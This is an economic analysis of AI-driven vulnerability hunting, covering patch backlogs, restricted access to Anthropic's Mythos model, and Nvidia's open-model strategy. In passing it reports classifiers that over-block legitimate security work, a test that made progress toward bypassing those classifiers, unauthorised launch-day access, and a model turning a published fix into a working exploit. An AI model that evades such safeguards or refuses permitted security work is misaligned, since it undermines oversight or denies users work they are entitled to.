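With p at 5%, the results are:

| Defender's runs | Attacker's runs | Chance that only the attacker finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 24% |
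| 10 | 1,000 | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

In the last row, the attacker spends ten times as much as the defender but almost always fails, because the defender has already searched thoroughly. But if the defender's model can never find the flaw and the attacker's model finds it in 30% of runs, ten runs give the attacker a 97% chance of finding it, however much the defender has spent.

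Real software has many flaws, and some are much harder to find than others. If a slightly harder flaw always remains, the number found might rise log-linearly with the tokens spent, as progress did on the institute's ranges. Suppose every tenfold increase in tokens reveals five more flaws. An attacker who spends ten times as much as the defender would then find about five that the defender missed, and Breunig would be right. He wrote that his conclusion holds unless models reach diminishing returns.

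Searches for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser provide some evidence that better models matter more than extra tokens. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla then found and fixed 271 while testing Mythos Preview. Neither source gives token counts, so the second search may also have used more tokens. Still, a twelvefold increase so soon after an earlier search suggests that the better model could find flaws that Opus 4.6 couldn't.

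The evidence from curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, is more mixed. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer describes a Mythos scan that found one vulnerability. The other four findings were three false positives and an ordinary bug, according to heise's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. Many people attributed this result to curl being among the most heavily checked programs in the world, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026). But other people's AI tools have kept finding problems in it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides from October, describes a steady flow of good-quality reports, although many concern bugs that aren't security flaws. One disappointing scan is therefore weak evidence that a program has few flaws left.

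Two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, are a clearer example of a better model changing what people can find. The flaws were decades old when researchers using AI showed in October 2026 that an attacker could use them to take over a server. Wiz, a security company that helped find the flaws, said that exploiting them took a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that frontier models made it much easier (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*).

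A single model probably stops finding new flaws in well-checked code eventually, but a better model can find ones it missed. Defenders therefore have to repeat their reviews with each new model, ideally before attackers can use an equally good one.

### What each side gets for a dollar

Companies that keep their source code private can search it directly for flaws, while attackers have to work from the finished program. With open-source software, both sides can read the code, but the developers see each change first and can fix a suspicious line without building a working attack. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes five exploitable flaws that the company's researchers found in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Developers fixed three of the flaws within days of introducing them, which left attackers very little time.

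Checking every code change for vulnerabilities is a continuing expense. Breunig expects security testing to become a separate stage of software development that runs until the budget is gone. He cites a price of $15–20 for each of Anthropic's automated code reviews. At that price, reviewing 50 changes a week would cost a company $39,000–52,000 a year.

Defenders can also share the cost of finding flaws. Suppose a thorough review of a software library, which is code that many programs reuse, costs $20,000, and 10,000 organisations use the library. If each buys its own review, together they spend $200 million, mostly to find the same flaws, whereas sharing one review costs them $2 each. For this reason, Breunig and Willison (2026) expect widely used open-source libraries to become more valuable. Some programmers had instead been recommending that AI agents rewrite small pieces of library code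 in-house.

A shared library is also a more attractive target. If an attacker can take $500 from each organisation that uses it, a flaw in the library is worth up to $5 million, while a flaw in one organisation's own code is worth $500. The users could match that $5 million by paying $500 each, but each would prefer to let the others pay. No organisation that stands to lose $500 will buy a $20,000 review alone, even though it could save the group millions.

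Attackers need only one flaw. If a program has ten serious flaws and its owner has a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all ten is 35%. Attackers can also choose the weakest of many targets. But they will usually leave a target alone if breaking in would cost more than they'd gain, so the owner doesn't have to outspend them. In one of Irregular's tests, which combined moving through a network with exploiting a known flaw, a success cost $965 on average. At that price, a business whose data would bring a criminal $800 is fairly safe. If a new model cuts the cost to $100, the same business becomes a profitable target even though its defenses haven't changed.

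### What finding and fixing flaws costs

The best early measurements come from a two-year contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. For the 2025 final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' automated systems searched 54 million lines of it. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software, and produced 11 patches for those. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

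The $152 figure understates the cost of fixing a flaw. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, it is the cost per successful submission, which could be a bug report or a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 54 different flaws, planted and real, or about $6,600 per flaw. Much of that money paid for seven teams to search the same code, a duplication that a shared review would avoid.

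Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 spent. The other 77% paid for ordinary computing, probably for conventional methods such as fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what breaks it. In this contest, the owners of the computers earned more from AI-assisted defence than the model providers did.

Models have since improved a lot. By May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic didn't publish the token cost, but other evidence suggests that tokens are no longer the main expense. Crosley notes that the UK institute spent under £1,000 on tokens to review its own research platform, but needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the findings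 that mattered.

Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days. If the tokens to find a flaw cost $150, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends eight hours checking it, the total is $950, of which $800 is for the engineer's time. Halving the price of tokens would reduce the total by only about 8%.

### From a report to an installed patch

The weakest part of the proof-of-work argument is the claim that defenders fix the flaws they find. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, and Openwall (2026), a security site, recorded an earlier count.

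| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% | 4,458 |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week, and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

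Some of the backlog is normal, because maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also miss patches that maintainers release quietly. It sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of those may be false alarms. But even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May 22, 61% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

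Many more findings haven't reached maintainers. Anthropic's models have flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms have checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic says this human review is the slowest step. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. Anthropic now publishes coded fingerprints of the findings it has reported or plans to report, but not of the rest. Outsiders can use a fingerprint to check a finding's details only after Anthropic releases them.

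Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Stenberg, by contrast, finds that problems are usually quick to fix once he has confirmed them. He spends most of his time on the reports, which rarely include fixes and often duplicate each other because several people run the same tools.

Companies that repair their own code move much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but the customers also didn't have to persuade a volunteer to accept their fixes.

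More tokens can help sort and fix bugs as well as find them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Careful filtering like this saves maintainers work, but they still have to decide which changes to accept.

A patch doesn't protect users until a new version includes it. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses fixes that developers have added to a project's main code but not to the versions people are running. Anyone can read such a fix and work out the flaw behind it. Crosley describes a researcher who had an open-weight model turn a published Chrome fix into a working attack. It took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40. InfoQ's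 *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) covers the argument that projects must therefore release patches faster.

After developers release fixes, users have to install them. When the PHP developers released their emergency fixes, website owners took hundreds of sites offline. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers were already trying tools written with AI. Sites running PHP 8.1 or older couldn't simply install a patch, because the project no longer updates those versions. Cloudflare blocked some attacks on its customers, which gave them more time but didn't repair PHP itself.

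### What the contest is worth to the companies selling tokens

A standard economic model shows how much both sides might spend if more spending always helped. Suppose a break-in would gain the attacker V dollars and cost the system's owner the same amount. If the attacker spends a and the owner spends d, the attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d). One more dollar is then worth Vd/(a + d)² to the attacker and Va/(a + d)² to the owner. Both stop spending when that value falls to $1, which happens when each has spent V/4.

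For a system worth $100,000, the attacker and defender each spend $25,000, and token sellers collect $50,000. If the price of tokens halves, both sides buy twice as many, so the sellers still collect $50,000. Breunig likewise wrote that the market value of an exploit sets the cost of defence.

If the owner gets four times as much protection per dollar, perhaps because of a shared review, the attacker's chance of success becomes a/(a + 4d). Each side then spends $16,000, the attacker succeeds 20% of the time instead of 50%, and the sellers' revenue falls to $32,000. The sellers therefore earn most when attackers and defenders are evenly matched.

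How this revenue divides between model providers and hardware vendors depends on whether Breunig or Sanfilippo is right. If any decent model will find the flaws given enough tokens, buyers will look for the cheapest tokens, often from open-weight models, and most of the money will go to chip owners. If only the best models find the remaining flaws, their developers can charge far more than the cost of compute, and each new release gives customers a reason to scan their code again.

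The sums needn't be large for each customer. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* estimates that one thorough scan of a company's code could use millions of tokens. If a scan uses 10 million tokens at $1 per million, scanning one application every week would cost a company $520 a year, and scanning 1,000 applications would cost $520,000.

These incentives don't show that any company is prolonging the contest to sell more tokens, though some people suspect it. A reader's comment under Schneier's post relays a blogger's complaint that reporting flaws without patches "looks like pressure to pay for protection". Stenberg called the publicity around Mythos an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". Both complaints are about how the effort looks from outside. Better evidence would be internal documents or a pattern of withholding cheap fixes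 from organisations that don't pay.

Anthropic and OpenAI also give defenders a lot of free help. That counts somewhat against the suspicion, though free services can also attract paying customers. Chainguard, which sells hardened versions of open-source software, does charge for earlier protection. According to OpenUK, Chainguard's customers and coalition members receive some fixes before the public does. This gives organisations a reason to pay, but it isn't evidence that Chainguard or any model provider wants more attacks.

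### Who can't keep up, and who helps them

Small organisations can often afford the tokens to scan their software but not the staff to check the results. Suppose a local electricity company has $20,000 a year for security. It could buy 200 scans at $100 each, but if the first scan returns 20 findings that each take eight hours to check, the checking costs $16,000 at $100 an hour. Most of the company's software probably comes from suppliers, so it may also have to wait for them to fix the flaws. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects systems like these to stay unpatched for years.

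Volunteer projects have the same problem, even when large companies depend on their code. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, Quintin (2026) points out that a few volunteers maintain PHP in their free time and argues that companies should contribute money and staff.

Some companies have started to help open-source maintainers with security. OpenAI pairs maintainers with engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits, who check every finding and help write patches. By June, they had worked on 19 projects, found hundreds of issues and merged dozens of patches. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Anthropic runs a free scanning service on its own machines, which curl joined in the autumn. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and GitHub among the companies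 that have pledged money to two open-source security programmes at the Linux Foundation. According to OpenUK, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have announced a much larger commitment of $5 billion and more than 20,000 engineers to deal with vulnerable open-source components.

GitHub's fund gives each selected project $10,000 over a year, plus training, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. At $100 an hour, that pays for checking about 12 reports at eight hours each. The average project in Anthropic's count has received between seven and eight reports, so the grant would cover checking them but leave little for repairs.

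The repairs wouldn't cost the industry much. If each of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch took an engineer two full weeks to fix, at $8,000 per flaw, the total would be about $36 million, or 0.2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic's two-week average likely includes time spent waiting. Finding engineers who know each project well enough for its maintainers to trust their changes would be harder than paying for the work.

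## Restricted release of Claude Mythos: safety, price and scarce compute

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it offered access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, and said it did not plan a general release. Its stated reason was that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic tried to let some defenders use the model before attackers could, which is when defenders gain most from it. But compute was scarce, and Mythos cost five times as much per token as Opus, so Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons to limit access.

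### How access widened between April and November

Anthropic named 11 launch partners: the three largest cloud companies, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $2.5 million to two security programmes at the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects.

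At the rough estimate of $425 per 100-million-token run, the credits would pay for about 235,000 runs, or 4,700 for each of 50 organisations. They were worth less than 1% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

On launch day, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos without permission, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. At the end of April, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. It was worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model.

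On June 2, Anthropic went beyond that plan and admitted about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

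A week later, Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to evade them. In a brief trial, the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a general way around them.

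On June 12, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said that it had to disable both for every customer to comply, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* dates Fable's return to July 1. Mythos returned first to a set of government-approved American organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

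From August 21, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code but could not give it their own instructions. On October 6, Anthropic began accepting applications for direct access to Mythos from security teams in general, and from individuals for defensive work.

Prices fell throughout this period. In September, Anthropic kept the base price of Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50 but cut the charge for re-reading cached text by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). On November 9, it lowered the price of both versions to $8 and $40, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column below estimates the average price for a coding agent that reads 300 tokens for each one it writes, with 90% of its input cached.

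| Release in 2026 | Input, per million | Output, per million | Agent's average price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $5.15 |
| June: Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $2.06 |
| September: Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 | $1.39 |
| November: Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $1.11 |

These averages assume that cached text cost a tenth of the input price until September, as it did for Opus 4.7, and that Mythos has the same cache discounts as Fable. On those assumptions, the average price fell by 78% in seven months, to about what Opus 4.7 cost in the spring.

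### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI also gives vetted users more access than it gives the public. By June, it was checking security researchers and organisations before letting them use models that could speed up their defensive work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes enrolling in OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and says Anthropic's is similar.

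GPT-6.2 Astra, which anyone can use, normally refuses to carry out attacks, much as Fable does. Anthropic's benchmark tables list GPT-6 Cyber separately from GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have a counterpart to Mythos.

### What each explanation predicts

Anthropic might have restricted Mythos to prevent misuse, to conserve scarce compute, or to protect a high price. In April, Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* made the case for the two commercial motives. It argued that Anthropic couldn't adequately serve its existing customers, and that any chip running Mythos was unavailable to them. It also argued that Anthropic needed pricing power to pay for more compute, and that keeping Mythos from the public would help preserve that power.

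| Motive | Who should get in | What they should pay | When access should widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing misuse | Organisations with critical software and good security, rich or poor | Any price, including nothing | When safeguards work, or attackers have equally good models |
| Conserving compute | Customers who pay the most per hour of chip time | Enough to limit demand, charged by the token | When new capacity arrives or the model becomes cheaper to run |
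| Protecting a high price | Customers with the most to spend, whatever their purpose | More than for a public model | When rivals sell something as good |

### Who got in

The launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world, as all three explanations predict. Volunteer-run projects with little money but very important code are more useful for choosing between the explanations. Anthropic gave credits to open-source security foundations and invited maintainers to apply, which fits the misuse explanation best. This evidence is fairly weak, though, because including these projects cost Anthropic little.

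Anthropic also turned down revenue by not putting Mythos Preview on general sale to drug companies or trading firms. Some of them would probably have paid $25 and $125 for work unrelated to hacking, and a company interested only in a high price would have sold it to them.

Because compute was scarce, restricting the release may have cost Anthropic little revenue. If Mythos Preview needed five times as much compute per token as Opus and sold for five times the price, Anthropic earned the same revenue per hour of chip time from either model. It could then refuse every Mythos customer, fill its chips with Opus work and lose no revenue.

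The October rules are better evidence that Anthropic wants to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access:

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Checking reported flaws, analysing malware, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
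| Specialized | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The upper two tiers limit how many people have access but not how many tokens they use. One engineer can run hundreds of agents, so a limit of 75 people saves little compute, but it reduces the number of people who could leak or abuse the access. Applicants need a paid account, but the published rules set no minimum spend, and Anthropic judges applicants on identity, security and past work.

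### What they paid

Mythos and Fable, the version anyone can buy, have cost the same since June. If Anthropic were restricting Mythos to keep its price high, it would presumably charge more for it than for Fable. The equal prices are the strongest evidence against the price explanation, at least from June on.

The explanation is harder to rule out for April and May. Mythos Preview was expensive, and outsiders don't know how much of the price was margin. The free credits don't settle the question, because a seller can use them to give early customers a discount without lowering the list price. Sellers also often charge a lot for a new product at first and cut the price as rivals catch up, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulated attack as Mythos within weeks.

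### When access widened

The timing weakens Anthropic's account. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9, it released Fable 5 and described its safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic may have been finishing its tests when it published the earlier statement, but the sudden change makes it doubtful that safeguards alone determined the release date.

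Anthropic had its SpaceX deal by May, so new compute may have helped, but the company was still rationing Fable at launch. Customers who paid by the token got full access at once. Subscribers got it at no extra cost only until June 22, after which they would have to buy credits until Anthropic had enough capacity. The compute explanation predicts this difference, because extra use within a subscription earns Anthropic nothing.

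Comparing Fable with Mythos lets us separate the two motives. A shortage of compute limited access to Fable, the version with safeguards. By November, Fable 5.2 was available on every paid plan, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, but customers still had to pass checks to use Mythos. Both versions run the same model, so a shortage of compute can't explain why only Mythos requires checks.

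OpenAI's policy is also evidence against scarce compute being the main reason for Mythos's restricted release. OpenAI told investors in April that it had expanded its computing capacity faster than Anthropic, yet it restricts the use of its models for hacking in much the same way.

The dispute with the White House is harder to judge. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, and other officials believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). That answer may be consistent with the rationing of Fable five weeks later, because serving 70 more organisations takes far less compute than serving every subscriber. If each of the 70 had spent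 $1 million a month, the total would have been about 2% of Anthropic's monthly revenue.

Preventing misuse is therefore the best explanation for the remaining restrictions on Mythos. Compute probably affected how quickly Anthropic widened access in the spring, as did the government, which Anthropic consulted about each expansion.

### Why the motives are hard to separate

An attack on a company whose software runs on a billion devices could cause enormous harm. Such a company also stands to lose the most money from an attack, so it will probably pay the most to prevent one. Choosing customers for safety will therefore produce much the same list as choosing them for profit. Serving fewer customers also saves compute, whether the motive is safety or profit.

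Fable's safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, also serve both purposes. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Fable's classifiers detect attempted distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says it is concerned that a copy could spread without safeguards, but a copy would also compete with Claude on price.

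Stratechery suggests that if open-weight models are worse, other companies have less use for chips, so Anthropic can also rent them for less. This effect is probably small, because many other companies are bidding for the same chips, but it gives a model provider another commercial reason to limit access to its models, which also makes misuse harder.

### Which defenders had to wait

The first Glasswing partners had about seven months to use Mythos before Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability, became available to download. That time was useful to companies that had engineers to check and fix what Mythos found. But Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access at the time, or 0.1% of that total even if it was only 200,000.

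Organizations without access to Mythos still benefited when partners fixed software they also used. For example, a hospital gets a safer operating system if Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows. But this doesn't help with flaws in a booking system from a small supplier without access, or with mistakes the hospital's own staff made when setting up the network. Early access also gave large security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks an advantage over smaller competitors.

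Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. In June, CyberScoop cited a report by the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP, which warned that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI. Anthropic answered that it was expanding access as fast as it safely could, and that its public models could already find and fix many flaws. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name the organisations it admitted in June. Outsiders therefore couldn't check how well its choices matched its criteria.

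Fable's release drew a different complaint because the classifiers also blocked some legitimate security work. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative at launch. Anthropic added that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but that is an average across all Fable users. If 2% of sessions involve security work, the classifiers could interrupt every one of them while the average stayed well below 5%.

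In August, Anthropic began offering smaller defenders the results of Mythos scans without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested patches can't ask for a working attack. Scans cost the standard token price. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use, and set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software. Indirect access is less useful to a company that wants its defences tested by simulated attacks, which require much freer use of the model.

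Since October, individual researchers have been able to apply for Defense Access with a paid account, a government photo ID and a phone. Organisations have to meet stricter conditions. From December 15, even the lowest tier requires login methods that resist phishing, such as hardware keys, and no longer accepts long-lived passwords for software. These precautions are sensible, but the organisations with the weakest security are the least likely to have them in place.

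Many small companies hire outside specialists to test their defences. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or public record can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can show evidence of recent work.

Defenders outside the United States also depend on American policy. The June order cut off foreign organisations that may still have been fixing flaws, and American organisations regained access to Mythos first. Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access with the American government, so a foreign electricity company that wants this access to test its grid needs Washington's cooperation.

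### Revenue against liability

Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for use, so it loses a sale whenever it turns an organisation away. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* attributes the release of Fable, despite Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos, partly to an "economic imperative". That pressure will grow as Anthropic's contracted compute arrives. Turning away a Mythos customer costs little while Anthropic's chips are fully used, because another customer can use the capacity, but if chips are idle, Anthropic loses all the revenue from that sale.

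Legal liability has the opposite effect. Suppose an anonymous customer brings a provider $200 a year after serving costs, and there is a one-in-10-million chance that this customer uses the model to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1,000, so a provider that had to pay for all of it would refuse the customer. If an identity check reduced the chance to one in a billion, the expected damage would be $10, and the provider would accept.

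If the law made the provider pay only 5% of the damage, its expected cost without a check would be $50, and it would admit the customer without one. A bank that brought in $1 million a year would be worth admitting in every case. A provider worried only about liability would therefore admit large customers first, and smaller ones once it could check them cheaply.

Regulation can cost more than liability. If Fable and Mythos made up 10% of Anthropic's sales in June, the 19 days without them put up to $240 million of revenue at risk, though many customers probably switched to Opus. Anthropic also needs the government's cooperation to expand access to Mythos, and another leak like the one on launch day would make that cooperation harder to get. Selling finished scans helps with both pressures, because Anthropic can charge for Mythos tokens without letting the customer control the model.

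## Nvidia's interest in wide access: open-weight models and sales to China

A model provider can turn customers away while its models are the best available, but Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run AI, whoever developed the models. It therefore benefits when good models are cheap and easy to get.

Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one increases demand for the other. Cheaper petrol, for example, helps to sell cars. AI models and AI chips are complements, so Nvidia has a reason to want cheap models and Anthropic has a reason to want cheap chips.

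### How a free model changes both companies' profits

In the earlier example of two markups in a row, customers buy Q tasks at a price of 100 − Q, and the hardware for each task costs 20 to make. The hardware vendor charges the provider 60 per task, and the provider charges customers 80, so customers buy only 20 tasks.

Now suppose another developer publishes an equally good open-weight model. Any cloud company can run it, so competition pushes the price of a task down to the hardware price, w. The vendor's profit becomes (w − 20)(100 − w), which is highest when w is 60. Customers pay 60 instead of 80 and buy twice as many tasks. The vendor's profit doubles, and the provider's falls to zero.

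The provider keeps some profit if its model is still slightly better. If customers value each task 4 more when the closed model does it, the provider can charge 4 more than the hardware price.

| | Hardware price | Customer pays | Tasks sold | Vendor's profit | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model only | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 |
| Closed model slightly better than a free one | 58 | 62 | 38 | 1,444 | 152 |
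| Free model equally good | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 |

In March, Dubach (2026) similarly argued in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that providers will struggle to keep their margins because switching models takes two lines of code, while Nvidia and the cloud companies earn money whichever model runs. But Anthropic's next accounts showed its revenue-to-compute ratio rising sharply in the second quarter. Dubach relied mostly on benchmark scores, and models with similar scores were evidently not yet interchangeable at work.

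Open-weight models have since become more capable of commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that nobody had used DeepSeek R1, the famous open-weight model of early 2025, for economically valuable work. They judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from the summer of 2026, capable of many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March.

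Vontobel reports that open-weight models account for most of the tokens on OpenRouter but only a small share of the spending. Hardware demand rises with the number of tokens, although a token from a small model needs less computation. Worldwide, closed models still handle about 80% of tokens.

The best open-weight model isn't especially cheap when its developer runs it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. That was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Moonshot was the only company offering the model for 12 days, until it released the weights and others could compete to host it.

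Cheap models can't increase Nvidia's sales much during a shortage, because the company already sells every system it can build. They would help Nvidia most once supply catches up with demand and it needs new customers.

### Nvidia's open models and the Hugging Face purchase

Nvidia gives away models of its own. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) says the company has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share open models. Fortune (2026) puts Nvidia's investment in its open models at tens of billions of dollars.

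Free models can pay off for Nvidia even if they earn no revenue themselves. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia recovers $1 billion of spending on a free model if the model leads to $1.33 billion of extra chip sales, which is about 0.3% of the revenue it expects this fiscal year. A smaller chip company would find this spending harder to justify, because most of the extra sales would go to Nvidia.

On September 3, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to share awards for employees who stay, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*. The companies expect to close the deal in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, as The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* reports.

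Huang's stated reasons are that open models broaden access to AI, spread AI leadership across companies, institutions and communities, and strengthen cybersecurity. He made similar points in a July open letter that, according to Nvidia, more than 200 companies and organisations signed. He also promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting rival chips and every cloud, and that developers would not have to use Nvidia hardware.

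Hugging Face's income can't explain the price. Nvidia is paying roughly 86 times the company's annualised revenue, which Outlook Business puts at about $150 million. The price equals about 15 days of Nvidia's operating income, and Morningstar's *Nvidia* calls the deal immaterial to Nvidia's results but strategically useful.

More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face to find and run models. Most of them will never design a chip, whereas Google and OpenAI, which develop closed models, are designing their own. Companies that run open models may therefore be more dependable long-term customers for Nvidia. According to Fortune, Nvidia has also guaranteed some customers' computing deals and could sell any leftover capacity through Hugging Face's hosting service.

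If Nvidia keeps its promise of neutrality, the purchase mostly supports a complement to its chips. But if new models on the site start to run smoothly on Nvidia's chips months before they do on AMD's or Google's, the purchase will also hold back rival chips, and customers could pay more for hardware even though the models are free.

### Why Nvidia also needs closed models

Nvidia has reportedly invested nearly $50 billion in model developers, almost four times the price of Hugging Face. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes Nvidia as known for working with closed-model companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which use many Nvidia chips, mostly rented from cloud companies.

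These companies also buy chips for research, which the worked example leaves out. Suppose the closed-model provider spends its whole profit of 400 on research hardware at the same price of 60. The vendor makes 40 on every 60, so it earns another 267, for a total of 1,067. It would still prefer the free model, which brings it 1,600. But if investors let the provider spend more than 1,200 on research hardware, which is three times its profit, the vendor earns more with the closed model.

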